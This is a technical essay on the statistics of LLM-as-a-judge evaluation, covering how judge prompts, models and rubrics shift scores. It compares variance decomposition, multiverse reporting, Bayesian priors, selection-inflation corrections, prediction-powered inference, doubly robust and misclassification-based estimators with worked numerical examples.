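In Brennan's earlier example, with one topic and two raters, the variance between students is 0.25, the student-by-topic interaction is 0.15 and the remaining error is 0.08. If the investigator wants to generalize to other topics, the reliability is 0.25/0.48, or 0.52. But an analysis of the one-topic data counts the 0.15 as ability, which gives 0.40/0.48, or 0.83.

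Repeating the study doesn't help if each repetition also uses a single topic. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite many high reliabilities, each from a different topic, as evidence that their scoring is reliable, but every figure is inflated in the same way. Likewise, ten papers that each find stable results with a different single judge don't show that the results would hold if the judge changed.

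### Messing's choice

Messing treats items and prompt wording as random, since a benchmark could have used other questions or phrased its instruction differently. He treats temperature and judge model as fixed because researchers choose them from a few distinct options, with no meaningful population to sample from. For one judge at one temperature, with $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ repeated calls, the main terms of his variance formula are

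$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{NVR}$$

The full formula also has two interactions with temperature. Neither version has a term for the judge model's overall leniency, so the interval covers a change of wording but not a change of judge. Suppose the shop scores 10,000 items with five wordings, $\sigma$ is 0.4, and the standard deviation between wordings is 0.03. Ignoring the smaller terms, the interval is ±0.027. The Sonnet update that lowered essay scores by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Sunkavalli's audit would move the estimate by almost five times the interval's half-width.

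Messing's formula for several judge models adds terms for their disagreements about particular items and wordings, but it still has no term for differences in their overall leniency. The interval therefore describes the average over the judges in the study. Messing recommends reporting, next to the estimate, how sensitive it is to fixed choices such as which judges are used.

This is a reasonable choice for a team that will keep its judge. Three named models are hardly a sample from a population, and three values would give only a very rough estimate of the population's variance. But by Brennan's test, a judge is random if next year's version of the benchmark would use a different one. A developer who reads the score as a lasting fact about the policy therefore needs an interval that accounts for a change of judge, which Messing's formula doesn't provide.

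### Is there a population to draw from?

The main objection to the variance reading is that nobody has agreed on a population of reasonable specifications. So $\tau$ describes a list that someone wrote, and sampling theory can't be used to decide which list is right. Leaving out the first of the shop's three wordings, for example, cuts $\tau$ from 0.098 to 0.06.

Brennan accepts that investigators may define the population of raters differently. One may count only university teachers with a doctorate, while another cares about schoolteachers. The first investigator's results are still valid, but they may be of little use to the second, who therefore needs to know exactly which raters they cover.

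The objection is stronger when the list contains different rubrics. Suppose B scores 0.8 on a rubric for completeness and 0.4 on one for brevity. The average, 0.6, is a composite score whose equal weights express how much the shop values each quality. It isn't an estimate of a single underlying quality that both rubrics measure with error. If the shop wants both qualities, the composite is meaningful, but the gap between 0.8 and 0.4 still doesn't measure uncertainty about the composite.

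Psychologists have had the same argument about data analysis. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every reasonable option at each step of preparing their data, run the analysis for every consistent combination, and show all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied this to a published study of whether the effect of fertility during the menstrual cycle on women's religiosity depends on whether they are single. The original analysis found a significant effect (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues found 120 defensible ways to prepare the same data, and only 7 gave a significant result.

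Steegen and colleagues also found that results for several outcomes in a second study depended heavily on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner", since that answer could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40, which they call deflating the multiverse.

The same remedy is available for judges. Most of the scale effect in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings disappeared without the −3 to 3 scale. Removing an ambiguous zero eliminates a source of disagreement, which is better than adding that disagreement to an error bar.

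Critics of multiverse analysis mostly accept it as a way to question a published result but doubt that it can answer a research question. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that it can't when the analyses don't share a coherent target. They describe Auspurg's reanalysis of a large multiverse in political science. Once she specified the target, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

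Even experts with the same data may choose different sets of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues cite two multiverse analyses of adolescents' well-being and digital technology use. Orben and Przybylski concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own multiverse analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

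Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the options, before combining them, into those that are equivalent in principle, those that are not, and those the researcher is unsure about. Paraphrases would normally be equivalent and different rubrics non-equivalent, and non-equivalent options should not be averaged together. Rohrer and colleagues reply that researchers will often be unsure, and may call options equivalent because that suits their result. The perfect-judge test has the same weakness, since people can disagree about what an instruction means.

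### Restricting the set or reporting a range

An evaluator can partly answer the objection by fixing the list in advance and admitting only specifications for the same task. The shop might write down one rubric, one scale and five wordings before it scores anything. $\tau$ then has a clear, though narrow, meaning. Registering a single specification in advance prevents the shop from picking a flattering result, but as Steegen and colleagues point out about data analysis, an arbitrary choice made early is still arbitrary, and the results of the alternatives stay hidden.

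Reporting a range avoids having to decide how likely each specification is. The shop's three wordings give values for B from 0.58 to 0.82. If short replies score 0.5 under all three, B's lead over A is 0.24, 0.06 and 0.15. The range for B's value is wide, but B is ahead under every wording. It would also be ahead in any weighted average of the three, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree that B is ahead.

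Readers may treat the most common result in a set as the most probable. Hall and colleagues call this the illusion of probability, as Rohrer and colleagues report. If ten near-identical paraphrases of a judge prompt give the same result and one substantially different wording gives another, the ten shouldn't count for more than the one.

A range can widen but never narrow as specifications are added. If specification effects are normal, the expected range is 1.7$\tau$ for three specifications and 3.1$\tau$ for ten, so testing more specifications makes the same judge look more sensitive. One badly written rubric can also set an endpoint. The evaluator should therefore report the number of specifications and the result for each, with an interval for item sampling.

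### Stating a prior and varying it

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a stated probability distribution for what the data can't determine. The evaluator can change the prior and see whether the conclusion changes. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for rankings without human labels. It first shows what the judge's scores alone can establish.

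Suppose a judge marks replies as pass or fail. It passes a share $a$ of the good replies and a smaller share $f$ of the bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of a policy's replies are good, the judge passes

$$f+\pi(a-f)$$

of them. This rises with $\pi$, so the better policy gets the higher pass rate even though $a$ and $f$ are unknown. The ranking is recoverable but the values are not. The result depends on an assumption that Vossler and colleagues call constancy: $a$ and $f$ are the same for every policy.

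With three or more score levels, even unlimited data may not determine which of two policies ranks higher. In the following invented example, a judge scores replies 1, 2 or 3, and both policies' scores are known exactly.

| | Share scored 1 | Share scored 2 | Share scored 3 | True mean if the judge is perfect | True mean if it gives half of the true 3s a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.10 |
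| Policy B | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.95 | 2.20 |

If the judge scores every reply correctly, A is better. If it gives top marks to only half of the excellent replies, B has twice as many of them as it appears to have, and B is better. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and in both the judge treats the two policies alike. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about the judge.

Vossler and colleagues supply that knowledge through a prior on the judge's errors. A second setting lets performance vary across judge-policy pairs. They compared their intervals with bootstrap intervals on several benchmarks. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the reference value.

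| Benchmark | Bootstrap | Bayesian, constancy assumed | Bayesian, constancy relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| TLDR (summaries) | 73% | 92% | 92% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54% | 56% | 72% |

Relaxing the constancy assumption barely changed the rankings, except on Omni-MATH, where coverage reached 90 percent at the loosest setting. Varying the prior this way shows which conclusions depend on that assumption.

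The prior wasn't the only source of the improvement, though. On GPQA, more than half of the gain came from discarding scores that judges gave to models from their own family. On MMLU-Pro, the version of the method in the table had a slightly lower correlation with the true ranking than the bootstrap did (0.82 against 0.83), although the paper says its method consistently ranks models more accurately.

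The method also treats judge sensitivity only as bias, because it assumes that each reply has one true score on an agreed scale and that the judge reports it with error. A prior can represent uncertainty about how lenient a judge is, but it can't settle whether the shop should reward completeness or brevity. To address that choice, the shop has to state its weights and show how the winner depends on them.

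### Choosing the specification after seeing the results

All of the variance calculations assume that the scores didn't influence the choice of specification. If an evaluator tries $K$ specifications and reports the one with the highest score, the result is too high on average, even if each specification alone is unbiased for the mean $\bar V$. When the specification effects are independent and normal with standard deviation $\tau$,

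$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k V_{s_k}\big]=\bar V+\tau\,m_K,\qquad m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

Here $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, and $\varphi$ is the normal density. The product in the integral is the density of the maximum, because one of the $K$ draws equals $z$ and the other $K-1$ are below it.

| Specifications tried | $m_K$ | Inflation if $\tau=0.03$ | Coverage of $\bar V$, with $\tau$ in the interval |
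|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.035 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.056 | 60% |

With ten specifications, the reported value is 0.046 too high on average. The last column assumes that item sampling is negligible and that the interval extends $1.96\tau$ to either side of the reported value. The interval then contains $\bar V$ only if none of the ten effects exceeds $1.96\tau$, which has a probability of $0.975^{10}$, or 78 percent. The shop could restore 95 percent coverage by adding a variance term that widens the interval from ±0.059 to ±0.077, but this wouldn't move the centre, which would still be 0.046 too high on average.

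Scoring new items with the chosen specification doesn't remove the inflation either, because the specification is just as lenient on the new items. The shop needs to report the average over all ten specifications, or rescore the replies with a specification that wasn't used in making the choice.

Selecting the specification most favourable to B can also make B appear better than A when the two are equally good on average. If $\tau_D$ is 0.019, the most favourable of ten specifications then puts B ahead by 0.029 on average, and the chance that at least one of the ten favours B is 99.9 percent.

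The inflation is smaller when the specifications resemble each other. If their effects have a correlation of $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so with $r=0.5$ the highest of ten estimates is 0.033 too high. Choosing the best of ten paraphrases for one judge therefore inflates the estimate less than choosing the best of ten different judges.

Messing used variances from a study in which judges rated political ideology to simulate a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best. The expected inflation was 0.26 points on a 1–5 scale (0.065 on a 0–1 scale), mostly because some judge models were more lenient than others. Averaging each score over five wordings and three judges reduced the inflation by 46 percent.

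Messing cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score. Those variants were different policies judged by human voters, so part of the winner's advantage may have been real. When the highest score is selected from specifications that differ only by chance, none of the winner's advantage is real.

The selected score is inflated as an estimate of $\bar V$, but it can still be correct for the specification that produced it. Choosing the specification that agrees best with human labels is easier to defend, because the choice doesn't aim for a high score for B. But the best agreement rate out of ten is inflated in the same way, so the shop should check it on labels it didn't use to choose the specification.

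## Do human labels or doubly robust estimators remove the dependence?

Human labels can keep the judge from changing the value an estimate converges to as the sample grows, though the judge still affects the estimate's precision. This requires labeling a random sample of the policy's own responses and using the same judge specification throughout. A doubly robust estimator can also remove the judge's effect on that value using labels on another policy's responses, but only if that other policy often writes responses similar to those of the policy being evaluated. Neither method helps if the outcome being estimated is the judge's score itself.

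### Correcting the average with labelled responses

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on a small labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average. Suppose the shop tests a policy C, whose replies solve 60 percent of problems. C answers $N=10{,}000$ requests, the judge scores every reply, and staff label a random $n=500$ of them. With $L$ for the labelled replies, the estimate is

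$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}J_s(x_j,y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}\big(h_i-J_s(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The first term approaches $V_s(C)$, the mean score under specification $s$. The second approaches $V_H(C)-V_s(C)$, because the labelled replies are a random sample of the same replies. $V_s(C)$ cancels in the sum, which leaves the mean human label $V_H(C)$. The target is therefore the same whether the judge is strict, lenient or biased toward long replies.

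The judge still affects the width of the interval. If staff labelled all 10,000 replies, the estimate would simply be the average label. Labelling only 500 adds an error that depends on how much the residual, the label minus the judge's score, varies from reply to reply:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{PP}})=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{N}+\Big(\frac1n-\frac1N\Big)\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels and $\sigma_{\text{res}}$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The table compares two invented wordings of the judge's instruction, each of which gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.3.

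| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge score | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Usual interval for that average | ± 0.006 | ± 0.006 |
| Average correction | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the residuals | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Interval after correction | ± 0.027 | ± 0.040 |

The first wording has the larger average error but gives the narrower interval, because its error is similar on every reply. With the second wording, the shop would need about 1,060 labels instead of 500 to get the same precision. The 500 labels alone would give ± 0.043, so adding a judge with the second wording barely narrows the interval.

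In a real study, the two corrected estimates would differ slightly, typically by about 0.013 if the difference between the two wordings' scores on a reply has a standard deviation of 0.3. This disagreement shrinks as the shop adds labels, unlike the specification variance $\tau^2$ of raw averages.

If the judge's scores were unrelated to the labels, the interval would widen to ± 0.050, which is wider than with the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a factor $\lambda$ in both terms. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the estimate above, and $\lambda=0$ gives the labels-only estimate. For large $N$, the best $\lambda$ gives a variance $1-\rho^2$ times that of the labels-only estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and labels.

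The specification must not depend on the labels that correct it. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) proves a version of this for a related problem, in which an algorithm predicts how models would score on benchmark questions they haven't answered yet. The algorithm keeps updating its predictions, but the estimate stays unbiased because each prediction uses only earlier results. A team could similarly revise its judge between batches of labels, as long as it finalizes each version before drawing the batch that corrects it.

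### When double robustness corrects the judge

The doubly robust estimator is useful when the labels come from policy A's replies and the shop wants the value of policy B. Let $w$ be the correct weight on one of A's replies and $\hat w$ the weight the shop uses. If the judge supplies the predictions and the staff label $h$ is the outcome, the average error of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}]-V_H(B)=\mathbb{E}_A\big[(w-\hat w)(J_s-h)\big]$$

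A doubly robust estimator's bias is the average, over replies, of the error in the weight times the error in the judge's score. If the weights are right, the judge's errors add no bias. Otherwise, replacing specification $s$ with $t$ changes the estimate by $\mathbb{E}_A[(w-\hat w)(J_t-J_s)]$.

The next table uses the shop's original example, where B's true value is 0.66 and rewording the instruction lowered the judge's average score for long replies from 0.9 to 0.6.

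| Outcome and data | Estimate, original wording | Estimate, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff labels, correct weights | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Staff labels, half the correct weight on long replies | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Staff labels, no long replies in the labelled log | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Judge's score as the outcome | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The correction removes the wording effect when it uses staff labels and overlap is good, meaning that A often writes the kind of reply B writes. Halving the weight on long replies brings back half of the effect.

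Poor overlap makes the estimate noisy even if the weights are exactly right. Suppose A writes long replies to only 5 requests in 1,000. Each long reply then has a weight of 160, and a log of 1,000 labelled replies contains about five long ones. Changing the staff label on one of them from 1 to 0 would move B's estimate by 0.16. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.18.

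If A writes long replies to only 1 request in 2,000, about 61 percent of such logs contain none. The correction then has no long replies to use, so the estimate is just the judge's raw average of 0.82 or 0.58. The calculated interval would extend only about 0.007 to either side, because the short replies in the log don't reveal any error in the estimate.

Long texts make this worse. Landesberg and Narayan simulated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens with exact weights. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, the typical error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as the sequences got longer, while the direct method's error stayed at about 0.01.

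Their experiment with real responses also shows that smoothing the weights is not enough. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent of the log to more than 80 percent, but importance weighting still ordered only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing prevents a few items from dominating the estimate, but it can't add responses that the old policy never produced. It also moves $\hat w$ away from $w$, so the judge's errors affect the estimate again.

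The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct method in that experiment, ordering 94.1 percent of pairs correctly against 94.4 percent. However, its correction compared two fits of the same calibrated judge score, not the judge's score with a real outcome. The experiment used the trusted labels only for calibration. The result therefore provides little evidence about a doubly robust estimator that has a human label for every logged response.

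In the table's last row, the judge's score is the outcome, so the estimator approaches $V_s(B)$. Changing the wording of the judge prompt can therefore still change the estimate.

### A benchmark with 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, is the most thorough attempt to correct judge scores for several policies at once. They took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and dropped 39 because of missing or unreliable token probabilities. Five policies answered each prompt:

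- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, the logging policy
- the clone, identical except for its random seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt asking it to imagine parallel universes and choose the best response
- an "unhelpful" policy, told to confuse and mislead the user

Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, to supply the reference labels. They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five shares of labelled responses, and repeated each combination 50 times with different random samples.

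A public sample of the data helps explain why the intervals around the raw judge averages missed the reference value in all 50 repetitions. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, calculated that the judge's average over 480 labelled responses was 0.840 and the reference average was 0.754. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61 percent of the responses. With 1,000 responses, an ordinary interval would extend about 0.008 to either side of the judge's average, which is about a tenth of the gap between the two averages.

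The method first learns how to convert judge scores into reference labels. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting rule that never assigns a lower label to a higher score. An optional earlier step also takes the length of the response into account. The estimate is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(J_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-\hat f^{(-i)}(J_i)\big)$$

where $\hat f$ is the conversion rule and $Y_i$ the reference label. This is prediction-powered inference with converted scores. The rule $\hat f^{(-i)}$ comes from a part of the data that excludes response $i$, so no label helps to make the prediction it corrects.

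A bootstrap that relearned the conversion rule for every resample produced intervals that covered the reference value 93 to 99 percent of the time in eight combinations of sample size and label share. Intervals that treated the rule as exact covered it only 15 to 52 percent of the time. With 1,000 responses and 50 labels, about 90 percent of the variance came from learning the rule.

Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the ranking. The typical error fell from 0.083 to about 0.023. The share of policy pairs in the right order rose from 90.9 to 91.8 percent with the simple conversion, and to 94.4 percent with the conversion that allowed for length. With 5 percent of the full set labelled, the length-aware conversion put 99 percent of pairs in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

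That 5 percent isn't the best use of a fixed budget if the aim is a precise value. Landesberg and Narayan show that the variance is lowest when the ratio of labels to judge scores is

$$\frac{n}{N}=\sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}}$$

where $c_J$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a judge score and a label, and the two variances describe the errors from calibration and from sampling responses. With their own figures, 0.064 for the cost ratio and 0.45 for the variance ratio, the result is about 17 percent.

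The judge needs so many labels partly because its scores correlate only weakly with them. The correlation in Sood's sample was 0.390. By the $1-\rho^2$ rule, using a judge with that correlation would give an interval about 8 percent narrower than one from labels alone, though adjusting for response length could narrow it further.

### Testing the correction on each policy

Landesberg and Narayan learn the conversion rule from the logging policy's responses and apply it to the other policies' responses. This works only if the rule's average error is zero for each new policy. To check, they label some of each new policy's responses and test whether the average residual differs from zero.

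The clone, the larger model and the policy with the changed prompt passed. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31, so its converted scores were far too high. Landesberg and Narayan advise against publishing a value for a policy that fails, unless the team recalibrates with that policy's own labels. They exclude the unhelpful policy from their accuracy and coverage figures, so the 95 percent coverage applies only to policies for which the conversion works.

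Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The recommended sample is 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.21, as Sood's figures roughly imply, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.021. At the study's significance threshold, the test would miss a bias of 0.03 about 86 percent of the time. The same 100 labels could instead be used to correct the policy's estimate directly, with an interval that shows the remaining uncertainty.

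A smaller experiment on programming problems used unit tests, rather than a second language model, to determine the true outcome. The judge, GPT-4o mini, predicted whether code would pass the tests. The conversion rule passed the check for two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. It failed for a policy told to write buggy code, with a residual of −0.280, and for GPT-4o mini itself, with a residual of −0.065. The judge overrated its own code even after calibration on another model's code. For the two policies that passed, using 97 labels reduced the typical error by 32 percent.

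None of these experiments tested sensitivity to the judge specification. The Arena benchmark used one judge prompt and one snapshot, and its assumptions include a stable judge and rubric. GPT-5 also received the same prompt as the judge. If that prompt led both models to reward the same irrelevant quality, the comparison could not reveal it.

### Two judges before and after correction

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* comes closer to a direct test, because two judges scored the same responses. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions in four subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B then judged whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the model's final choice. PPI++ used about 120 to 215 labels per model and subject. The table gives the estimates for Gemma 3.

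| Subject | True accuracy | Raw: Mistral, Gemma 4 | PPI++: Mistral, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.738 | 0.776, 0.710 | 0.742, 0.741 |
| Biology | 0.766 | 0.699, 0.667 | 0.807, 0.805 |
| Law | 0.334 | 0.723, 0.480 | 0.367, 0.361 |
| Engineering | 0.39 | 0.476, 0.242 | 0.427, 0.429 |

Correction reduced the average gap between the two judges' estimates from 0.128 to 0.005 over both models and all four subjects. In law, the raw estimates differed by 0.243 and both were far too high. After correction, they were nearly equal and close to the truth. The experiment changed the judge model but not its prompt, although the derivation also applies to a new prompt.

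However, corrected estimates can agree and still be wrong, because they use the same labels and share any error in them. In biology, Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen 2.5's, but PPI++ estimated this difference at 0.149 with one judge and 0.137 with the other. When the study doubled the labels, the estimates were still 0.142 and 0.133, and neither interval contained the true value.

The paper links this failure to the judges' poor quality in biology. But in theory, a poor judge widens the interval without moving its centre. The estimates miss by nearly the same amount under both judges, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the labelled questions. The larger miss is about 3.5 standard errors, which is more than an unlucky random sample would normally produce.

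### Correcting with error rates instead

Misclassification correction takes a different route to the same target. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As before, a judge that passes a share $a$ of good replies and $f$ of bad ones has an overall pass rate of $p=f+\theta(a-f)$, where $\theta$ is the share of good replies. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

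$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat a-\hat f}$$

For policy C, suppose the judge's first wording passes 90 percent of good replies and 45 percent of bad ones. It passes 72 percent overall, so the corrected value is (0.72 − 0.45)/0.45 = 0.60. If the second wording passes 80 percent of good replies and 40 percent of bad ones, it passes 64 percent overall, and the corrected value is again (0.64 − 0.40)/0.40 = 0.60. The difference between the two pass rates, $a-f$, is called Youden's index and measures how well the judge separates good from bad replies. The correction multiplies any error in the overall pass rate $\hat p$ by $1/(a-f)$, so the method is unstable when the judge is weak.

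Two papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 favour different methods. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes misclassification correction, with intervals that account for both the test items and the labelled ones. According to the paper, this method stays unbiased when the two sets come from different distributions, unlike existing approaches. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the conditions under which prediction-powered estimators have smaller variance in large samples. It concludes that they are often, though not always, more reliable for the same number of human labels.

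Landesberg and Narayan's results support both claims. On 9,999 pairs of Arena responses, their method had intervals of ± 0.015, against ± 0.135 for misclassification correction, and both had coverage near 95 percent. Part of this ninefold difference arises because misclassification correction had to turn the judge's score into a yes or no, while their method kept the full score.

Their method did worse when they changed the make-up of the labelled set. The first response won about 51 percent of the test pairs. The estimate was 0.14 too low when the first response won only 30 percent of the labelled pairs, and 0.14 too high when it won 70 percent. The bias of misclassification correction stayed below 0.007.

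In the shop example, suppose only 30 percent of the labelled replies are good, although 60 percent of C's are. With the first wording, the judge passes 58.5 percent of the labelled replies, so the average correction is 0.30 − 0.585 = −0.285. Prediction-powered inference would estimate C's value at 0.435. Misclassification correction would still give 0.60, because the error rates $a$ and $f$ are the same for the labelled replies and C's replies.

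That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates for every policy. In biology, Mistral Large passed 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured the effect of labeling only Qwen's responses and applying the resulting error rates to both models. The next table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen.

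| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Shared error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Law, Mistral | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |

With shared error rates, $f$ cancels from the comparison, and the corrected lead is simply the raw lead divided by Youden's index:

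$$\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\hat a-\hat f}$$

The correction divides the difference between the policies by a positive number, so whichever policy wins under the raw judge also wins after the correction, usually by more. In biology, the correction made a wrong result much worse, and its intervals excluded zero. In law, the judges disagreed about the winner both before and after the correction, although the intervals included zero. PPI++, which used labels for both models, put Gemma 3 ahead under both judges.

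The evaluator could estimate each model's error rates separately, but this requires labels for both models and can still give a very imprecise result. For Gemma 3 in biology, Mistral's Youden's index was only 0.094, and the interval for the lead with separate rates ran from −0.635 to +0.528.

The paper recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the policies before sharing a calibration, but passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero under both judges, yet shared error rates gave Qwen a significant lead of 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, although the two models were practically tied.

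### How the guarantee fails

Prediction-powered inference loses its guarantee if the judge that scores all the replies differs from the one that scored the labelled replies. If $s$ was the old specification and $t$ is the new one, the estimate approaches

$$V_H+(V_t-V_s)$$

Suppose the shop estimated its correction of −0.12 with the first wording and then scored C's replies with the second. The estimate would be 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52. With the wordings swapped, it would be 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. Either mismatch brings back the full effect of the rewording, and the interval doesn't widen to reflect it. A model alias that starts pointing to a new model would cause the same error, even if nobody changed the prompt.

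The shop can fix this failure without new labels by having the new judge score the old labelled replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this works for both kinds of correction.

The error from reusing a correction on a new policy is harder to fix because the fix requires new labels. In the earlier example, correcting B's average with labels on A's replies gave 0.78 instead of 0.66.

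Switching to win rates doesn't avoid the problem. Sood proposes converting the difference between two judge scores into the probability that the reference labels favour one response, since judges may be better at comparing responses than at placing them on a scale. The conversion must still be valid for new prompts and policies.

Sood's evidence for this approach is also weaker than it looks. In 49 comparisons of the base policy with another policy on the same prompt, the judge gave tied scores 23 times and picked the right winner in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 correct results came from comparisons with the deliberately unhelpful policy. For the clone and the policy with the changed prompt, the judge was right in 4 of 8 cases.

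A team can also lose the guarantee by using the same labels to design the judge and then to correct it. Suppose the shop adds all 500 labelled replies to the judge's prompt as worked examples. The judge can then copy each reply's label, which makes every residual zero. The correction is then zero too, so the estimate is again the judge's raw average, and its interval is far too narrow. Trying many wordings and keeping the one that agrees best with the labels has the same effect, but milder.

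Choosing the wording with the highest corrected estimate causes a different bias. If two corrected estimates typically differ by 0.013, the highest of ten is about 0.014 too high on average. This bias is much smaller than the 0.046 for raw scores in the earlier example, and it shrinks with more labels. To avoid both biases, the shop can choose the wording with some of the labels and calculate the correction with the rest.

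### Labelling instructions are a specification too

All these methods replace the judge's standard with the human labelers' standard, which depends on the labelers' own instructions. The shop's staff mark a reply 1 if it solved the problem. Suppose a new guide also requires that the customer not need to write again, and only 50 percent of C's replies meet this standard. The average corrections become −0.22 and −0.14, and both wordings of the judge's instruction now give 0.50. The estimate still doesn't depend on the judge, but it has fallen by 0.10 because the guide changed.

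By the earlier test, this is a change of target. The interval doesn't account for it because all 500 labels follow the same guide. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the reference label agrees on average with the judgement people would reach after ideal deliberation, and they treat the choice of label as a question of governance outside their statistics. In their benchmark, the labelling instruction was a prompt for GPT-5, so a different prompt would have defined different true values.

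Differences between raters who follow the same guide behave more like specification variance. Suppose staff members differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 0.05. If one person labels all 500 replies, that person's leniency becomes part of the correction, and more labels from the same person won't remove it. If ten people each label 50 randomly chosen replies, the standard deviation of the error from leniency falls to about 0.016.

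## How can judge sensitivity be measured and reported?

An evaluator can measure judge sensitivity by scoring the same responses under several specifications chosen in advance, then separating the variance between specifications from the variance between items. The evaluator can also use the results to predict how precise a different design would be. This method works well for finding the largest source of variance, but three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ.

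### Scoring the same items under every specification

The procedure below follows Solomon Messing's, with the policy comparison added.

1. Write down the target and the list of specifications before scoring anything.
2. Draw a random sample of requests, and store each policy's responses to them.
3. Score every response under every specification, with repeated calls.
4. Fit a model that splits the variance of the scores by source.
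5. Use the estimated variances to project the standard error of other designs, and pick one.
6. Run that design and report the results for each specification.

Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five calls per combination, or 450 calls for one judge. All the wordings must share the same rubric, answer format and scoring method, or they may measure different things.

A single faulty wording can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to wording. In a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, Messing excluded a wording that had caused many responses to be cut off because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter. The remaining wordings contributed about 3 percent of the variance of the average. Including the faulty wording and counting its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70 percent.

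### The model and the projection

For item $i$, wording $v$, judge $m$ and call $r$, at one temperature, Messing's mixed model is

$$Y_{ivmr}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+\lambda_m+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}+(\alpha\lambda)_{im}+(\phi\lambda)_{vm}+\varepsilon_{ivm}+\rho_{ivmr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $\phi_v$ is the leniency of wording $v$ and $\lambda_m$ is the leniency of judge $m$. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\lambda)_{im}$ is positive if judge $m$ scores item $i$ higher than the item's average and the judge's leniency would predict. The last two terms are the part of the score for a combination of item, wording and judge that the other terms don't explain, and the variation between repeated calls.

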